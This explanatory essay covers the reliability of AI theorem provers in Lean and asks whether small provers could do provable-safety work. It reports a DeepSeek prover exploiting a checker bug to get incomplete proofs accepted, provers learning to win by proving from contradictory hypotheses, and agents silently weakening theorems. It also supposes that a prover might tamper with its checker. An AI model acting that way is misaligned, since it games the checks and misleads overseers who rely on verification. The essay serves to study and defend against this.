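The first version of DeepSeek's paper, from 30 April 2025, reported that the 671B prover had solved 49 PutnamBench problems. The 7B prover, writing proofs without reasoning first, had unexpectedly solved 13 that the larger model had not, bringing the combined total to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that its proofs often took a detour through cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and that the larger model's proofs did not.

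The 7B model's Putnam scores already looked odd. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems without reasoning and only 11 with it, although reasoning improved its score on every other benchmark in the paper.

The next day, in the Lean forum's thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the paper's example proofs from the 7B model relied on the lemma-searching tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial. Rute noticed that one of them ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran the first example through the Kimina team's checker, which marked it as incomplete. Pietro Monticone then confirmed that both were incomplete in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used.

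The fault was in Lean's front end, which reads the code and reports errors. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains that the old front end could, in some circumstances, fail both to warn that part of a proof was missing and to pass the theorem to the kernel. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that prover's checking script relied on Lean's messages and that the new prover's script probably did the same. If so, the script counted a proof as correct when Lean reported no problem. The kernel never accepted a false proof, because the front end never passed it one. Later versions of Lean had already fixed the bug.

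Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, warned publicly that the PutnamBench proofs might be "nonsense" (InfoQ, 2025). He was right about the published examples but not about the 671B model's 49 solutions. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran all 49 through a stricter checker called SafeVerify and reported on 3 June that they had all passed. He also compared the Lean statements with the original problems and found mistakes in two of them that made the problems much easier. Correcting these mistakes, which were unrelated to the front-end bug, reduced the score to 47.

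DeepSeek acknowledged the bug in a revised paper, which forum members discussed in August. According to them, the paper reported that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and that the 671B model's outputs showed no such behaviour. The forum members don't say how many of the 13 extra solutions remained valid.

The developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, suspected that the 671B model had also used the bug, because the revised paper no longer credits that model with solving the miniF2F validation problem whose published proof was faulty. But the paper's first version lists that problem among those solved during training, when V3's sketches and a 7B prover produced many of the solutions. The proof therefore suggests that DeepSeek had at least one faulty proof while it was building its training data, but doesn't show that the 671B model had found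 the bug.

### Why training rewards errors in the checker

A prover trained on a proof checker's verdicts gets the same reward for a correct proof as for a faulty one that the checker accepts. GasStationManager therefore expected every prover trained by reinforcement learning to exploit a flaw in the checker once it had found one.

GRPO gives an accepted attempt the largest advantage when all the other attempts at the same theorem fail. It therefore reinforces success most strongly on the hardest theorems, even when an attempt passed the checker only because of a bug. A mathematical idea usually helps with a few related theorems, but a bug that hides a missing proof may work on almost any theorem, including false ones, so training can reinforce the bug far more often than any single idea.

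Rute wondered why, in that case, DeepSeek's provers had not used `apply?` everywhere. Leni Aniva guessed that DeepSeek had stopped training before the trick could become dominant. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any of the previous prover's proofs, although both projects used the same testing environment.

Expert iteration and distillation can spread such a habit further, because a wrongly accepted proof becomes a training example for the next model, which can then learn the trick without discovering it on its own. The Goedel team trained on proofs from both of DeepSeek's provers and used Lean 4.9, so it was exposed to the same bug unless its own script did more than look for error messages. A team that trains on another model's proofs can protect itself by rechecking them with a newer, stricter tool.

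### Stricter checks

Rute recommended several checks to DeepSeek. Not all of them would have caught this bug.

| Check | What it does | Would it have caught the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file | Compiles the code and reports errors | No |
| Listing axioms | Shows which axioms the theorem depends on | Yes, because Lean could not find the theorem |
| lean4checker | Sends the compiled proofs through the kernel again | No, because the compiled file did not contain the theorem |
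| Comparison with a reference | Confirms that the file proves the required statement | Yes, because the required theorem was missing |

Comparing a file with a reference also stops a different kind of cheating. On the forum, David Xu posted a file that redefines the square root so that √x is x, and then proves that √2 = 2. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because under the new definition the theorem means that 2 = 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because its compiled statement differed from the one in the reference file.

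The published proofs have held up well under stricter checks. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audited 438 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72B Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`. All of DeepSeek's proofs and 186 of Kimina's passed the strictest test. The other eleven used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code, so anyone who accepts them has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Goedel-Prover-V2 had no proofs to audit, because the files published as its miniF2F proofs contain only the problems, with `sorry` where the proofs should be. Outsiders have to run the model themselves to confirm its score.

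### The kernel bug of July 2026

None of these checks helps if the kernel is wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

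Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check certain parameters in the definitions of some data types. An invalid term there could lead to a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. According to Lean's release notes, the bug worked even against comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed a separate kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not affect comparator.

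Kumar's file also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The file exploited both Lean's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developer had fixed only a week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, so independent checkers have still rarely, if ever, been needed to catch a false proof that someone believed.

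A proof written in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger the July bug, because triggering it requires code that builds a definition and sends it straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such code. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker has other ways to get a bad term to the kernel, and the kernel must be able to reject it wherever it comes from.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a whole project. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision and also proved it consistent, so it can never accept a proof of False. The official kernel checked Claude's proof, so users don't have to trust Claude, but they still have to trust that the official kernel was right in this case, that the set theory behind the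 proof is consistent, and that Lean's compiler translated con-leche correctly. A second version in Rust reduces the risk from the compiler. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so strict checking of finished proofs need not be slow.

### What Lean cannot check

Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the theorem is misstated. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, showed this with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He deliberately misstated it, using the fact that subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. For example, replacing p + q = n with p + q − n = 0 lets p = 3 and q = 3 satisfy the equation for every n from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted his proof, but when he tested 999,998 even numbers, the pair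 added up to the right total for only one of them.

Similar mistakes get into benchmarks by accident. One miniF2F test problem gives the value of an expression containing the fourth root of 11 and asks for the value of another. The version that the Kimina and DeepSeek teams used was essentially this:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
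    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

Lean treats the exponent 1 / 4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The "fourth root" is therefore 11⁰, or 1, and every power of it is also 1. The hypothesis h becomes 1 = 1/5. Since this is false, any conclusion follows from it, and the proof needs no algebra. Kimina-Prover did not solve the problem, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it from the contradiction. That proof would pass every check in the table above.

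Thomas Zhu, who found the mistake, described it in a forum thread, Lean Zulip's *ProverBench* (2025). The thread is mainly about ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of them misused or at least contained the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The Lean version states these values as axioms about every such function. The function that is always 0 is a counterexample, so Eric Wieser could prove False from these axioms in one line. In this case, listing the axioms would at least have revealed the problem.

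Niels Voss looked at three of ProverBench's number theory problems and found all three false as stated. Because false statements lower a prover's score and contradictory hypotheses raise it, the 671B model's 59.1% on ProverBench is hard to interpret.

Yang and colleagues estimated how common such errors are in miniF2F by having a language model compare each problem's wording with its Lean version. The model judged 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items to be mismatched. That is close to the rate human experts found in another project, but this doesn't show that the model flagged the right problems.

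The same kinds of error can affect training, because teacher models wrote or judged many of the training statements. Lean checked the proofs, but a teacher's misreading of a problem still entered the training data. If the hypotheses of a training problem contradict each other, the quickest way to earn the reward is to find the contradiction. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had learned to do this during reinforcement learning. This habit can help someone find mistakes in a specification, but it can mislead someone who checks only whether Lean accepted the proof.

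One simple defence is to ask a prover to derive False from the hypotheses alone before trying the theorem. Rute recalled that DeepSeek tested the training statements for its first prover this way. The test would have caught the miniF2F problem above, but not the misstated Goldbach conjecture, whose assumptions are consistent.

Otherwise, someone has to read the statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. He thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice. The statements of recent theorems can be much harder to read. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. He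 thinks the proof's existence is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because most mistakes would have made the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

Readers also have to check that the Lean code covers the claim they care about. OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

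### Can hidden traits pass from teacher to student?

A teacher may also influence a student in ways that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generated unrelated data, such as number sequences. Students trained on the numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that Cloud and colleagues also found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

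Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. This is probably because, when both start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate one kind of output moves its parameters towards the teacher's, which makes its other behaviour more like the teacher's as well. The effect may be narrower still, since the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

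In most of the teaching across the three prover families, the teacher and student had different base models. Claude's traces went to a Qwen model, as did the proofs from DeepSeek's provers. The clearest exception is DeepSeek-V3, which shared a base model with the 671B prover that learned from its plans. A hidden trait of V3 could therefore have reached that prover, but would have been less likely to pass from there to the 7B prover or to Goedel-Prover-V2. This is only an inference from the training histories, since Cloud and colleagues did not test provers.

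A prover that inherited such a trait still couldn't get a false theorem past a sound kernel. But the trait could affect which theorems the prover proves, because Lean checks only the proofs it receives. A failed search is already weak evidence that a statement is false, and it is even weaker if the prover may fail selectively.

A Lean file is also a program that runs on the computer doing the checking. Forum members pointed out that Lean code can run operating-system commands, so a prover could in principle tamper with the checker, though they had not seen one do so. As a precaution, Buzzard ran Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. `lake check` also uses a sandbox by default.

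The kernel doesn't protect against errors or hidden traits in the text around a proof, such as reasoning traces and explanations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. Such a mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but it means that readers can't treat Lean's approval as evidence for the written argument.

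Translations of problems into Lean are also unchecked, and an error in one can do more damage because it changes what the proof establishes. If one model writes the statement and a related model proves it, a shared bias could produce a slightly too weak statement and a valid proof of it. A second translation by an unrelated model might expose the error, but someone would still have to read both versions and decide which was right.

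## Can weaker models replace frontier ones in provable-safety work?

A safety proof is about a real system, such as a water tank or a piece of software, so somebody has to describe that system formally before a prover can start. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general plan for this kind of work. They argue that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI system but can't rule it out, so they want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee.

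### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. Ideally the verifier produces a formal proof, but an upper bound on the probability of failure also counts.

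Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. These are some of their levels:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A trained black-box simulator (1) | A causal model that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
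| Verifier (0 to 10) | Ad hoc testing (1) | A formal proof (9) | A proof short enough for people to read (10) |

A Lean prover improves only the verifier. The strength of the whole guarantee also depends on the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property with a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

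(1 − ε)^n

If a controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day and about 7% for 30 days, even if the proof is perfect. The real system may do much better, but the proof doesn't establish that.

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, compares guaranteed-safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate what a building or bridge can bear. It objects that guaranteed-safe AI goes far beyond such methods, because its supporters hope to get very strong formal guarantees from their models.

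### The argument for weaker models

The case for using weaker models to write safety proofs can be put in six steps:

1. A formal proof can guarantee that a system meets its specification, relative to a world model. This is Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal.
2. Finding such a proof is hard, but checking it is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. They say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking.
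3. An unreliable model can therefore write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again.
4. A model can do much of the proving without having dangerous capabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be possible for systems below ASL-4. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale of Anthropic's on which level 4 and above roughly mean human-level or superhuman intelligence.)
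5. Small open provers already write proofs that Lean accepts, as the three families of 2025 show.
6. Small provers can therefore replace frontier models in producing safety proofs.

Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Kleppmann concludes that weaker models can replace frontier ones. The ASL-4 threshold depends on how dangerous a model is, not how large, so a frontier model below that threshold would suit Dalrymple and colleagues' argument as well as a small prover would. Lin and colleagues and Leang and colleagues argue that strong provers need not depend on very large models, but they are writing about theorem proving, not safety.

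Dalrymple and colleagues also have in mind a system that would train only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would know little about the outside world. The provers of 2025 don't fit this description, because most of them started from general-purpose models such as Qwen. Leanstral 1.5, the strongest open prover, doesn't fit it either, because it learned to edit files and run shell commands. NanoProof, which learned from mathematics and code, comes closer but is far weaker than these provers.

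The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that a small prover can take over writing proofs, that developers can build such a prover without frontier models, or that weaker models can do the whole job, including the specification and the world model.

### A tank that must not overflow

The earlier tank example combined the controller and the water in a single rule. An engineer would describe them separately. Suppose the tank must never hold more than 10 units of water, and the controller opens the inlet whenever a sensor reads below 8. The world model says that the sensor never reads more than 1 unit too low, that an open inlet adds at most 1 unit per step, and that a closed inlet adds nothing. In Lean:

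```lean
-- The controller opens the inlet when the reading is below 8.
structure Step (level reading next : Nat) : Prop where
  sensor  : level ≤ reading + 1
  filling : reading < 8 → next ≤ level + 1
  closed  : 8 ≤ reading → next ≤ level

theorem stays_safe (level reading next : Nat)
    (start : level ≤ 10) (w : Step level reading next) :
    next ≤ 10 := by
  have s := w.sensor
  rcases Nat.lt_or_ge reading 8 with r | r
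  · have f := w.filling r
    omega
  · have c := w.closed r
    omega
```

The proof has two cases. If the reading is below 8, the level is at most 8, so the next level is at most 9. Otherwise the inlet is closed and the level can't rise.

Now suppose the real valve takes two steps to close, and water keeps flowing in at full speed until it does. The level could be 8 while the sensor reads 7. The controller leaves the inlet open, and the level rises to 9. The sensor must now read at least 8, so the controller tells the valve to close, but two more units flow in and the tank reaches 11. Lean still accepts the proof because it is correct for the modeled tank, whose valve closes faster than the real one.

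The specification could be wrong too. If the tank feeds a pump that burns out when it runs dry, the theorem doesn't protect the pump, because it allows the tank to be empty. The choice of `Nat` is also a modelling decision. Water levels aren't always whole numbers, and a program that rounds 10.4 down to 10 would report an overfull tank as safe.

| Task | Could a small prover do it? | What Lean checks | What needs judgment about the real tank |
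|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the limit of 10 | No | That the statement makes sense as Lean code | Whether 10 is safe, and whether there are other dangers |
| Describe the sensor, valve and flow | No | The same | Whether the real parts behave this way |
| Translate the controller's program into Lean | A small translation model might | The same | Whether the translation matches the program that runs |
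| Prove that one step is safe | Very probably | The whole proof | Nothing |
| Extend the proof to any number of steps | Very probably | The whole proof | Whether the tank starts at or below 10 |
| Keep the guarantee valid in use | No | Nothing | Whether the valve has worn or the sensor has drifted |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers of automatic controllers routinely write specifications, such as staying within a safe region. They also want it to be possible to monitor the world model's assumptions while the system runs. For the tank, a second sensor could do this by measuring how quickly the inflow stops.

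### Can a small prover take over the writing of proofs?

A weaker model can probably replace a frontier one for a problem as simple as the tank, but real software is much harder. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved very few of the theorems in VeriSoftBench, while frontier coding agents can now prove nearly all of an easier subset.

Leanstral is not a small prover, but it shows that an open model can go further when it has a large budget and can run Lean. Mistral AI had it analyse a real implementation of AVL trees, which are search trees that rebalance themselves to stay shallow. Leanstral proved that inserting an entry takes at most 48 steps per level of the tree, plus a constant. It then related the tree's height to the logarithm of its size, so insertion and deletion both stay fast as the tree grows. The proof took 2.7 million tokens, about 90 times the limit for one uncorrected attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2,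 and Leanstral had to condense its earlier work 22 times.

Frontier models have worked on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic turned the property each test checks into a theorem about every possible input.

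EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, another proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

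The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to a published standard.

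The guarantees for the "123 secure libraries" cover only the code that the 239 test programs exercise, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The world model describes a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. OpenNET notes that the model leaves out problems with multiple threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware.

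The project shows that a frontier model can write security proofs for ordinary software, work that used to take experts years. It doesn't show whether a small prover could have done part of it, because Anthropic did not report testing one on the same theorems. A fair comparison would use the same theorems, feedback and computing budget, and the small Lean provers would first have to learn Rocq or work from Lean translations.

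Neither a small prover of 2025 nor a larger model could write a 600,000-line proof in one attempt, so a person or a program has to split the work into lemmas. Many of these may be as simple as showing that an index stays inside an array, and a small prover could plausibly handle those. Hilbert already divides competition problems this way between a large planner and a small prover. If the same division works for software, small provers could write most of the proof, though a frontier model would still design it.

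*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) supports this division of labour. In its Lean case studies, AI agents were effective at local proofs once the overall structure was fixed, but unreliable at designing that structure. However, the study tested current agents, not small provers.

Teams that verify real programs are choosing frontier models for now. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the entire run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. The project combined frontier models with expert guidance. Axiom, which is not the company behind AxiomProver, also built its proof-writing agent on the latest frontier models.

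The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper came out, has made a similar bet. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. ARIA (2025) explains that it dropped the plan because, based on the trend across the last four or five frontier models, it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon "by default". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists that part of the programme as cancelled, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now divides the work between long-term foundations and applying current AI to real problems. These choices are evidence of what practitioners find convenient or expect to work, but they don't establish what small provers can't do.

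### Can developers build a small prover without frontier models?

Weaker models can build a modest prover, as NanoProof shows. Nobody has shown that they can build one as strong as Goedel-Prover-V2, since Claude or other large models contributed to the training of all three prover families. If a small prover owes part of its skill to frontier models, its success can't show that those models are unnecessary.

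The best reply is that the teacher generated the training data once, offline. People can inspect that fixed set of examples, and Lean can recheck the proofs in it. The teacher doesn't have to run during the safety project, see the system's design or be trustworthy. The student also isn't limited to what it copied, since Goedel-Prover-V2-8B later outscored its 671B teacher.

How well this reply works depends on why someone wants to avoid frontier models. It works well for a company that can't send its designs to an outside provider, or for a regulator who doesn't want a possibly deceptive system involved in the safety work. It works less well for someone who wants provable safety to be independent of the companies that build frontier models.

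The reply also assumes that the small prover needs no more training data from the frontier model. But the problems it has to solve change, and training on school algebra is little help with proofs about the timing of valves. Training the first Goedel-Prover on variants of some inequalities hardly helped it with variants of others. Lean and its library also keep changing. If every new domain and every major update requires new training data, the frontier model will still be needed to produce it.

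How often a frontier model is needed again depends partly on how many training examples each new subject takes. DeepSeek's cold start used a few hundred, and Kimina's used about 20,000. Experts could write a few hundred without a teacher model, but writing 20,000 would be a major project. DeepSeek's figure may be misleadingly low, because its student and teacher shared a base model.

Lean's feedback could reduce the need for a teacher too. Once a prover can solve some problems in a new domain, expert iteration can start from those successes. The first few are hard to get, so a good supply of easy problems might help more than a strong teacher. Engineers on a safety project could produce easy problems by simplifying their own system, for example by assuming the tank has a perfect sensor and a valve that closes instantly. None of the three teams tested this kind of bootstrapping on a new engineering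 domain.

### Who may use a frontier model as a teacher?

The terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models. A narrow Lean prover hardly competes with a general assistant, but general models now also write Lean proofs, so a prover's developers can't be sure that the terms allow them to train on those outputs.

Enforcement has also become stricter. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training, and said it was strengthening its systems for detecting this. An automatic detector might also flag a legitimate team that asks for 20,000 reasoning traces in a similar format, as the Kimina project did.

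Developers can get around this by using open models. The Goedel team got its proofs from DeepSeek's published provers and its problem variants from Qwen, and a company can't take back weights people have already downloaded. Open general models are also strong enough to be useful teachers, since an agent running DeepSeek V4 has solved every problem in PutnamBench. Restrictions on closed models may therefore make small provers slower or more expensive to develop, but they are unlikely to stop the work unless open models fall much further behind closed ones or their developers stop releasing weights.

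Using an open teacher removes the dependence on a particular company's permission, however, not the dependence on large models.

### Can weaker models do the whole job?

The evidence is much less favourable for writing specifications and world models. The small provers are given a finished theorem to prove, so their scores are almost no evidence of whether they could write either one. The closest evidence comes from small models that translate problems into Lean statements. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, for example, translated about 76% of Olympiad problems correctly. If a safety case needed ten translations, each with an independent 76% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 6% of the time. These models also start from a precise problem, which an engineer would first have to define.

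When Leanstral looked for bugs in Rust code, it had to infer the intended behaviour, and most of the violations it proved did not point to real bugs. Frontier models do better on small tasks. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark for generating verified programs, and found Claude Code's specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems. But each problem came with a description of what the program should do. To write a safety specification for a tank, a model would first have to identify the dangers.

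Specifications can sometimes come from something that already exists, with little help from a model. The 123-library project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests written by people. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads Rocq code and automatically generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. Frontier models then produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. A small prover could use such specifications as well as a frontier model could. But the method requires a correct reference, such as the textbook's code, and a new physical system or AI model may not have one.

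Where there is no such reference, even strong agents need close supervision. In the case studies on scientific computing, results improved most when experts specified the intended representations and assumptions in advance. Without these instructions, agents could silently change the numerical meaning of a problem, add unsound assumptions or weaken the theorem. In the tank example, an agent might make the proof easier by assuming that the sensor is always exact. Lean would accept the new theorem, and only someone who read the assumptions would notice the change.

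Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about ordinary software. They discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalize part of Anthropic's code, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but Tolmach and Klaus write that such a run doesn't yet answer the question "is this code correct?" They argue that as proofs get cheaper, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, model and assumptions. If so, replacing a frontier model with a small prover saves money on proofs, which are already getting cheaper.

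Small provers could still help people examine a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, and a prover is well suited to testing the consequences of different assumptions. An engineer could ask the prover to show that the tank's level stays within 10 when the valve closes one step late, then two. With a one-step delay, the level peaks at exactly 10 and the proof succeeds. With a two-step delay, the prover can instead prove that an overflow is possible. The engineer then knows that the design depends on the valve closing no more than one step late, and has to measure the valve's actual delay.
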